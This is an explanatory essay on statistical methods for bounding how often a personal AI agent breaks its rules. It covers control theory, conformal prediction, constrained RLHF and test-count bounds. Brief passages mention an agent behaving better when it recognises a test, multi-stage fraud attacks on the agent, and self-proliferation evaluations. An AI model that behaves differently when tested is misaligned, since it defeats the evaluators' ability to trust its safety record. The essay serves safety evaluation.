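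For rule A1, though, this means that rushed actions are the most likely to go ahead without proper notice, and many users would most want to be asked about those. The joint constraint doesn't prevent this, but separate budgets can. In one of Ono and colleagues' examples, a small passenger aircraft may have up to a 1% chance of failing to keep to its itinerary, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

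The best split of the allowed risk also changes as events unfold. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) therefore let the controller choose the split each time it plans, along with how strongly it will react to disturbances.

### Planning again with a fresh budget

Controllers of this kind rarely follow a plan to the end. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again.

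Suppose the personal agent replans before every action, and every plan limits the risk of a violation over the next 20 actions to 1%. The agent can assign almost the whole 1% to the next action and plan to be very careful during the other 19. It then takes that action, makes a new plan with a new 1%, and repeats this. Every plan satisfies its constraint, but each action the agent takes can carry a risk of almost 1%. The chance of a violation can reach 18% over a day and about 75% over a week. A shield that checks each decision separately fails for the same reason.

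Requiring, at every step, a 0.99 chance of finishing the rest of the day safely can fail in the opposite way. Wang and Gros point out that a plan may meet the limit at the start and still, through bad luck, lead to a situation where the chance of finishing safely is much lower. If no plan from there reaches 0.99, the controller has no permitted action.

They solve this by comparing each new plan with the old one. From the current situation, the new plan must keep at least a set share of the old plan's remaining chance of finishing without a violation. The overall probability is then at least the first plan's probability multiplied by all these shares. If the personal agent's first plan for the day has a probability of 0.995 and the promised probability is 0.99, each of the 19 later plans may give up about 0.027% of the remaining chance. A permitted plan always exists, because the agent can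 carry on with the old one. The agent also doesn't get a new allowance for risks that have passed. After ten notices have arrived in time, a first plan that spread its risk evenly has a 0.9975 chance of getting through the other ten. The new plan's chance must be close to that, whereas a fresh allowance would let it fall to 0.99.

This works for a mission with a fixed end. Wang and Gros leave rolling horizons to later work. The personal agent's designers would have to choose a period. A new 1% budget every morning keeps the risk to 1% for each day but not for the year.

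*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) offers another solution, for systems with linear dynamics. New measurements affect only the objective the controller optimizes, while the constraints are still based on predictions made at the start. As a result, the chance constraints hold for the steps the controller actually takes. However, they limit the chance of violation at each step, so a limit for the whole mission would still have to be divided among the steps.

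### When nobody knows the distribution

A phone that is off for a weekend causes a delay that is practically impossible under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 hours. If the designers trust only the average and the standard deviation, they can use the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with those two values. The margin for a single notice then rises from 4.7 hours to about 20. The margin for a joint limit over 20 notices rises from 6.6 hours to 89, or nearly four days, and few users would keep an agent that waited that long.

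Data can take the place of the assumption. In the scenario approach, the designers collect *N* records of the uncertain quantity and choose the cheapest plan that would have worked in every one of them. Geng and Xie give a number of records that is always sufficient:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+n\right)$$

*n* is the number of quantities that the plan has to set, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the chosen plan's violation probability is at most ε. Suppose each record contains one day's 20 delays and the agent uses a single margin, so *n* is 1. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, the formula requires 800 days of records. An exact condition, which for *n* = 1 is (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, requires only 299. The margin is then the longest excess delay in those 299 days. If the delays are independent and normal, this will typically be about 7.4 hours, compared with 6.6 hours for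 a designer who knew the distribution. Because each record covers a whole day, the limit is joint without Boole's inequality, and the margin is not needlessly large when notices are late together.

More flexible plans need more data. With a separate margin for each of the 20 actions, the formula gives a minimum of 4,600 days, or more than twelve years. The method also requires that the days be independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the problem be convex, which means roughly that a plan halfway between two acceptable plans is acceptable too. A halfway point makes sense for waiting times but not for the wording of letters.

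Conformal prediction needs fewer records. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to control robots that share a space with people or vehicles they can't direct. The researchers first train a program to predict how the others will move. They then measure its errors on *K* further recorded trajectories and sort them from smallest to largest. The bound is the error in position (*K* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The error on a new trajectory will fall within this bound with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the distribution and however poor the predictor. The robot then plans for the worst movement within the bound, so its whole task succeeds with at least that probability.

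For ε = 0.01, the smallest usable *K* is 99. For the personal agent, the margin would be the longest excess delay in 99 days. A hundredth day is as likely as any other to have the longest excess delay of the hundred, so the chance that its delay exceeds the margin is at most 1%.

Conformal prediction needs only 99 days here, while the scenario approach needed 299 to reach the same 1%, because conformal prediction's 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. For one particular set of 99 days, the chance that the resulting margin fails on more than 1% of future days can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With 299 days, it is at most 5%. A buyer gets an agent calibrated on one particular set, so a guarantee with a stated confidence level is more useful to them.

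Yu and colleagues also assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect how the others move, which they consider reasonable for a cautious car among pedestrians. This assumption is doubtful for the personal agent, because a user who receives 20 notices a day may stop reading them. Records from a quieter agent would therefore be misleading.

A change in the agent itself is easier to handle, because its designers know exactly how the new version differs from the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version already known to be safe and limits how much more often the new version may take any action. If the safe version of the personal agent pays without asking after 2% of ambiguous messages, and the new one would do so after 30%, a limit of 3 on the ratio would hold the new version to 6%. The limit also prevents the new version from doing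 anything the safe one never did. Data from the safe version determine the highest ratio that keeps the expected loss below the user's chosen limit, and the agent discards and redraws proposed actions to stay within that ratio. In tests on medical questions and molecule design, the method kept risk within the limit, and moderate limits sometimes improved the molecules because the system wasted fewer trials on unusable ones. The guarantee is again an average over possible calibration data, and it assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before.

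### Predicates that are learned and uncertain

The agent can look up when it sent a notice, but whether "yes, sort it out" approves a £400 payment is something it has to infer. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, introduced probabilistic signal temporal logic for conditions of this kind. Ordinary signal temporal logic combines inequalities on measured quantities with operators such as "always" and "eventually", each over a stated stretch of time. In the probabilistic version, an inequality can contain a random quantity α whose distribution the system learns from data. The predicate is true at time *t* if:

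$$P\big(\lambda_{\alpha}(s_t) < 0\big)\ >\ 1-\varepsilon$$

where λ (lambda) is a function of the state *s_t* that is negative when things are as they should be.

In the main example, a simulated quadcopter has to fly under a ceiling without knowing where the ceiling is. A classifier learns from sensor readings which points around the quadcopter are clear, and the quadcopter must stay where the probability of being clear is above 0.95. The classifier's first estimate placed the ceiling too high. The quadcopter would have hit the ceiling if it had relied on that estimate, but it updated the estimate at every step.

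The personal agent could treat approval the same way and pay only while its estimated probability of approval is above 0.95. A correction from the user would lower that estimate the next time a similar message arrived. At an estimate of 0.7, however, neither "the user has approved" nor "the user has not approved" would count as true, since neither has a probability above 0.95. The rule would need a default for such cases, and the obvious one is to ask the user.

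The 0.95 is the classifier's confidence score, not a violation rate. A further problem is that "always" applies the threshold at each moment separately, whereas PCTL can attach one probability to a requirement over a whole path. If 20 decisions each carry a 5% risk of violation, Boole's inequality bounds the chance of at least one violation only at 100%, which guarantees nothing.

### Training under a safety constraint

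For a language model, the designers choose the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, not a plan with a few waiting times. They can still impose a constraint on the result. Thomas and colleagues did this in 2019 with what they called Seldonian algorithms. The user of such an algorithm supplies a measure *g* of unsafe behaviour, defined so that a positive value is unacceptable, and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy:

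$$P\big(g(\text{trained model})\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The algorithm divides the data in two, using one part to train a candidate and the other to compute an upper bound on *g* that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designers keep what they had before.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of responses and a second model learns to predict their choices. They trained one such model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. During training, they made the limit stricter than necessary so that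 the chatbot would be likely to pass the final test.

The researchers tried the method on three small open models. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged one of the resulting models less harmful than a model trained with an earlier method in 46% of comparisons, and more harmful in 29%. To test the guarantee, they repeated the procedure 30 times with δ at 0.1 and never got an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, since 30 successes rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

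The result also differs from a limit on violations because 1 − δ is a confidence level for an average score from a learned model. If 99 responses have a harm score of −1 and the hundredth has a score of 90, the average is below zero and the chatbot passes. The guarantee also requires prompts to come from the same distribution as before, but attackers' prompts won't.

A designer could turn the average into a violation rate by scoring each violation as 1 and every other response as 0. But the bound that Chittepu and colleagues use in their experiments, based on Student's *t*-test, would be useless for rare violations. A sample without any violations has a standard deviation of zero, so the upper bound is also zero, however many responses the testers examined. Hoeffding's inequality, which they give as an alternative, avoids this problem but would require about 15,000 responses without a violation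 to confirm a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Exact binomial bounds such as Clopper and Pearson's require far fewer.

A single response is a poor unit for analyzing an assistant that people use over months. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the interaction as a Markov decision process without an end and proves that its two training methods converge to the best policy that meets a limit on expected total harm. If harm is the number of violations, an undiscounted expected total of 0.01 implies a chance of at most 1% of any violation, by the same reasoning as Boole's inequality. But the paper discounts the total, and at 0.99 per action, a violation at the end of the personal agent's week would count only a quarter as much as one at the start.

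### Policies that are probably close to the best

The guarantee in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) concerns people's welfare and includes no rule that the agent could break. Each person rates possible states of society, and a formula combines the ratings into a single welfare score. A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any starting state, its expected future welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for unlucky samples, because the planning method simulates a limited number of futures and asks a limited number of people to rate them.

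Such policies provably exist if the agent's model of the world is accurate enough, but it must be very accurate. Suppose society tolerates a shortfall of a tenth of the possible range of welfare, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the true chance of some outcome is 50%, the model's estimate must be between about 49.975% and 50.025%, and the model must be equally accurate for every action in every state. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the permitted error is a hundred times smaller.

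Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that anyone could build such a model, and propose a weaker standard for any agent, including one based on a language model. A filter removes every action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy could not achieve a set minimum of welfare. If no action remains, the agent stops. The less accurate the model is, the more actions the filter removes, until the agent can do nothing.

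The theory also assumes that people's preferences never change, so it can't address Mitelut and colleagues' worry that an agent could gradually alter what its user wants. A minimum for total welfare doesn't protect any particular person. An agent could meet it while taking hundreds of actions that the people affected had not approved, as long as the results were good overall.

### How bad a violation is

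A chance constraint has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how serious each violation is. Suppose two versions of the personal agent each spend money without approval in 1% of weeks. The first renews a £5 subscription, and the second pays £5,000 to a fraudster. Both satisfy a constraint that requires at least a 0.99 probability of compliance each week.

In financial terms, as Geng and Xie explain, a chance constraint is a limit on value at risk, the smallest amount that a loss stays within with a given probability. At the 99% level, both versions have a value at risk of £0. Conditional value at risk, which Rockafellar and Uryasev developed for financial portfolios, is the average loss in the worst ε of cases:

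$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(L)\ =\ \min_{c}\left(c+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big]\right)$$

*L* is the loss, and the value of *c* that gives the minimum is the value at risk. For the second version, *c* is 0 and the expected loss is £50 a week, so the result is £5,000 when ε is 0.01. The result for the first version is £5. A limit of £100 would allow the first version but not the second.

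Conditional value at risk is never lower than value at risk, so keeping it below a threshold also satisfies the chance constraint at that threshold. It is often easier to optimise because it keeps a convex problem convex. Controllers that replan at every step can use constraints of this general type. For linear systems, *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves that if the first planning problem has a solution, all the later ones do too.

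A tail limit is difficult to apply to an ethical requirement because someone has to put every violation on one scale. A bank statement shows the cost of an unapproved payment, but not the harm done by an unapproved letter to the user's sister. A tail limit can also permit what the rule was meant to forbid. An agent that spends £5 without approval every week has a conditional value at risk of £5, well under the £100 limit, although it breaks rule A1 each time. Designers who care about both the number of violations and their severity would need both a chance constraint and a tail limit.

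The tail limit is harder to check. In 1,000 weeks of records, the worst 1% is ten weeks, so a single emptied bank account among them would largely determine their average.

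## Estimating violation rates from a finite number of tests

Counting violations is simpler than measuring their severity, and it doesn't require a model of the agent. Testers treat the agent as a black box, run it many times, check each record against the predicate and count the failures. They often count zero failures even though the true rate is almost never zero, so they need a way to estimate the rate from the count.

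### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose the personal agent goes through *n* independent test weeks drawn from *D* and breaks rule A1 in *k* of them. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *k* or fewer violations is:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

The chance of a result at least this good falls as the violation rate *p* rises. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance equals δ, so at any higher rate the chance is below δ.

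The bound holds for every number of trials and every true rate, including those near zero, where a safe system's failure rate should be and where approximations based on the normal distribution are unreliable. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason in an acceptance test for controllers that a vendor supplies as a closed program or a remote service. A run fails if the controller exceeds a safety limit or doesn't complete its task, so a controller can't pass by stopping early.

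With no violations, only one term of the sum remains. Solving (1 − *p*)^n = δ gives an upper bound of:

$$1-\delta^{1/n}$$

To show with confidence 1 − δ that the violation rate is at most ε, testers need *n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) independent trials without a violation, which is close to ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small.

| Permitted violation rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
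|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, while showing that the violation rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. If each trial is a single action, the personal agent completes 299 trials in 15 days, but a record with no violations then supports only a 0.99 probability of compliance per action, not per week.

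A single violation in the 299 weeks raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the agent fails. At 95% confidence, a test that tolerates one violation needs 473 weeks, and one that tolerates two needs 628. At 99% confidence, they need 662 and 838 weeks. These longer tests are less likely to fail an agent that meets the requirement. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of completing 299 weeks without a violation but a 92% chance of having at most one in 473. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% also meets the requirement, but it would fail the 299-week test nearly four times in five.

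A confidence level of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good. If a company tested only bad agents, every agent that passed would be bad.

### Looking at the results and carrying on

Suppose the testers find one violation in 299 weeks and decide to continue to 473. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass. It has a 5.0% chance of 299 clean weeks, and a 2.6% chance of one violation in those weeks followed by 174 clean ones, which makes 7.6% in total. If the testers would also have continued to 628 weeks after a second violation, the total is 9.3%. If they were willing to extend the test any number of times, the agent would be certain to pass eventually.

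The harm comes from being free to extend the test, so testers can safely watch the results arrive if they have committed to a rule such as "pass only if the first 299 weeks are clean".

A confidence sequence allows that freedom. It gives an interval after every trial, and with probability 1 − δ all of the intervals contain the true rate. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to having a valid interval at whatever moment the data lead the testers to stop. The method in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) extends each interval on both sides of the observed rate by:

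$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

Bounding small rates this way takes many trials. With δ at 0.05 and no violations at all, *r_n* falls to 1% only after about 32,300 trials. A simpler formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which assigns 6/(π²*n*²) of the permitted error to the *n*th look, requires about 139,000. Both formulas rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the low variance of the results when violations are rare.

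A few planned looks require much less extra testing. If the testers plan at most five looks and allow each a 1% chance of error, the total chance of error is at most 5% by Boole's inequality. They can pass the agent after 459 weeks without a violation, after 662 weeks with one violation, after 838 with two, and so on.

### Many agents and many rules

A company that tests ten versions of its agent and ships one with a clean record has ten chances to get that record by luck. If all ten have a true violation rate of 1%, the probability that at least one gets through 299 clean weeks is about 40%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) addresses choosing the best of *K* configurations and allots each an error probability of δ/*K*. With ten versions and δ = 5%, this is 0.5% each, and a version needs 528 clean weeks instead of 299. Choosing a winner by any method and then testing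 it on 299 new weeks usually takes less testing.

Testing many predicates at once causes the same problem if the makers report only those the agent satisfied. If the claim is that the agent follows all ten of its rules, the makers can avoid this by counting a week as a violation if the agent breaks any of them. The test then has one predicate, and 299 weeks without a violation are enough.

### Trials that aren't independent

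Suppose the 299 test weeks come from 30 simulated users with about ten weeks each, and whether the agent breaks the rule depends entirely on how the user writes. The sample then contains 30 independent trials, not 299, and observing no violations supports an upper limit no lower than 9.5% on the violation rate. Running one script 299 times is worse because it measures the agent's randomness on that script and provides no evidence about other users.

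Trials can also depend on earlier trials, for instance when an agent keeps its memory from one week to the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model by Klotz with two unknowns: the overall probability of a failure, and the probability of a failure immediately after another failure. If the second is 50%, failures cluster and the stretches between clusters are longer. An agent with an overall rate of 1% would then have about a 22% chance of getting through 299 weeks without a violation, and testers would need 591 clean weeks to have 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. GS and colleagues avoid this dependence by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state before every run. This is a good rule for testing, but it prevents failures caused by accumulated memory from appearing.

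### Tests unlike real use

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. Operating systems, for example, fail far more often at some sites than at others. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

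For the personal agent, suppose 2% of real weeks involve something the test weeks never include, such as a death in the family. The 299 clean weeks limit the violation rate to 1% in the other 98%. In the worst case, every unusual week contains a violation and the overall rate is almost 3%. More test weeks of the usual kind could not bring this figure below 2%. To do that, the testers would have to find out what happens in the unusual weeks and include it in the tests.

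An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test would defeat the calculation altogether, and so would a rater who misses violations.

### Estimating rare violations without waiting for them

Showing that a violation rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a violation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. For each model and type of input, they used about 4.3 billion runs to find 256 tokens for which this event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tried to estimate these probabilities with only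 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

The methods that worked best use importance sampling. Testers draw inputs from a different distribution *q*, in which the event is common, and weight each result by how much rarer that input is under the real distribution:

$$P_{x\sim D}(\text{violation})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{violation on }x]\right]$$

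Suppose the personal agent fails mainly when a user cancels an approval and then mentions the payment again, which happens in one week in 1,000. Testers could stage this situation in half of 1,000 test weeks. If the agent fails in 50 of those 500, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Measuring this rate without staging would take tens of thousands of ordinary weeks. The estimate depends on knowing how often the situation occurs in ordinary weeks and on the test distribution *q* covering every way the agent can fail.

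Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output, to find inputs that make the token more likely. This fails if such inputs are too hard to find. They also tried a method that needs no examples of the event. It records the model's internal activations, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts in every pairing. This turns 65,536 runs into over four billion artificial activations. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than always guessing one constant.

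In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) show that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily the scoring penalises underestimates. Their own method divides the rare event into stages, each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies the probabilities. It was more accurate than the recombination method on two of the three models and about equal on the third. The recombination method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a guarantee, and it did better when underestimates were penalised heavily. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do with a real agent.

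This work covers only single tokens from toy models, while a breach of rule A1 takes many tokens and several actions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study something closer to a breach of A1: the chance of a harmful response to any given query. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample responses from that version, and weight each response by how likely the original model is to produce it.

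### Forecasting from a smaller sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from test queries to larger deployments. A query that produced a safe response might produce a harmful one if asked again, so they measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

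Suppose that one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. On the scale −ln *p*, these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so the value falls by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the value is 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The pattern is a straight line when the value and the number of queries are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the actual method fits this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

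They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

| Forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | The same for a log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
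| Share of queries above a threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the method's average error was only 0.05, measured in the probability itself rather than in powers of ten.

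These forecasts could warn a developer that violations are likely to appear soon, even if a test found none. They can't replace the Clopper–Pearson bound, because they have no confidence level and depend heavily on ten queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the deployed model would receive the same kinds of queries as in the tests. For the personal agent, the testers would have to run every test week many times, instead of once, to measure its elicitation probability.

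### A lower bound on one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. The bound is certain, so it has no confidence level. A model's possible responses form a tree in which each token leads to further possible tokens, and the model assigns every branch a probability. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful responses would give the exact chance of harm, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

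The method searches part of the tree of possible responses. When a partial response is already harmful, the program adds its probability to the total and stops following that branch. This is valid because harm is a safety property here, so nothing the model adds later can undo it. Unsearched branches can only add to the total, so the total so far is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. To find harmful branches quickly, the program favours those where the model's internal activations resemble its activations on known harmful responses. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be low but still correct.

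The experiments used small open models and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting, enough for ordinary sampling to produce about a dozen to a hundred complete responses.

| Request | Model | Highest lower bound from the tree search | Upper bound from sampling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0.00000000000003 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0000006 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
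| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00000004 | about 0.09 |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.000001 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Sampling never found a harmful response, so its lower bound was always zero. The search did find harmful responses, which developers can use for further training.

A lower bound on the harm rate can refute a claim of safety but can't support one. If a maker promises a harm rate below one in ten million on the bomb request, a lower bound of six in ten million proves the promise false. The same bound can't refute a promise that the response will be harmless with probability 0.99, or that the true harm rate is below 5%. It can't confirm either promise, because the search gives no upper limit. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful examples they found that the model can't be certified as safe, but this follows only if "safe" means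 a harm rate of zero or a rate below the lower bound.

The certainty also depends on the test for harm. In three of the experiments, the test was a short list of forbidden words, so a response that named a hacking tool while warning against its use counted as harmful. For the personal agent, the same search could be run on one ambiguous letter, adding up the probabilities of responses in which the agent pays. This would be a good way to prove that a particular letter is dangerous.

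### Clean records of a task with several steps

Some violations need several things to go wrong in order. For an unauthorised payment, a fraudulent letter might have to get past a filter, convince the agent, pass the final check and satisfy the bank. Testers can start the agent at each of these four stages and try many times. If nothing goes wrong at any stage, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues call the result a clean sheet. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026), they ask how many attempts in real use it covers.

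The chance that a four-stage attack succeeds depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the attacker has to succeed at all four stages in a row. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this happening within *B* attempts is at most (*B* − 3)*p*⁴. If the attacker keeps all progress, because the agent remembers that it has already trusted the sender, the four successes can be spread across the *B* attempts. The chance is then roughly (*Bp*)⁴/24 while *Bp* is small. If checkpoints save some of the progress, the chance lies between these two cases.

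Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones in a task related to an AI spreading by itself. If every milestone had a success probability of 8.8%, forty failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time. If each failure erases all progress, the model must pass the four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. A series of 169 attempts contains 166 possible runs of four, giving a total risk of just under 1%. The record therefore supports a 1% limit on the risk, with 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

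The gap widens quickly. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean results if a failure erases all of the attacker's progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. The personal agent's designers therefore have a practical reason to clear its memory after a suspicious letter. Testing is also wasted on stages that an attacker is almost sure to pass eventually, so an efficient test concentrates on the other stages.

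The samples can be this small because the chances of passing each stage are multiplied together, which requires a strong assumption. At every point in real use, the chance of passing a stage must be no higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The assumption fails if the same odd phrasing fools all four stages, just as it could fool two detectors at once. If one letter in 100 is phrased that way, multiplication gives a risk of one in 100 million for a single letter, but the true figure is one in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect this. Earlier work also found that estimates built from milestones can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

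### Where testing runs out

Engineers reached the limits of black-box testing decades ago with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one test machine and 114 years with 10,000.

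Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't close the gap. In one program Littlewood and Strigini examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken 340,000 years. They explain that the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only through another long run without failures. Retraining a language model changes far more than a typical bug fix does.

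Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. The personal agent is such a system. If a simulated week takes ten minutes, 299 of them take about 50 hours on one machine, although checking the records may take longer. Testing is therefore practical for a requirement of 0.99 per week, but not for one in a billion.

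Littlewood and Strigini also put the limit in a form that is easy to remember. Starting from a prior that favours no particular failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for a time *t*₀ without failure will run for a further time *t* is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 299 weeks without a violation, the chance that the next week has none is 299/300. The chance of no violations in the next 299 weeks is one half, so a guarantee for a year needs a much larger sample than a guarantee for a week.

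### The Bayesian reply, and the prior it needs

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them count that knowledge as evidence. The difficulty is that they would need to know a lot. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The assessor must already have believed that the chance was about 46%, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

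With few or no failures, the result is also very sensitive to details of the prior that nobody can justify, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, for example 80% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.1%. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes.

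For the personal agent, let θ (theta) be the confidence that the rate is at most *g*, where *g* is below the permitted rate ε. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at *g* and the rest just above ε. After *n* clean weeks, the confidence that the agent meets its requirement is:

$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-\varepsilon)^n}$$

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean weeks for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
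|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Strong prior confidence considerably reduces the testing needed, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that it could make the mileage required for self-driving cars feasible. But the assessor must be confident that the rate is well below the one the makers want to establish. If the assessor is 80% sure only that the rate is at most 1%, then *g* equals ε, and the confidence they can claim stays at 80% no matter how many weeks pass without a violation.

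The belief itself needs evidence. A proof that the payment program works correctly would be good evidence about payments, but not about letters. A record of earlier products is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which a method that has succeeded in all *n* previous projects has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again, if the assessor started with no opinion. To reach 90%, the company would need to know that eight earlier agents had met the 0.1% limit, and showing this would have taken thousands of weeks without a violation for each agent. The new agent would also have to be similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

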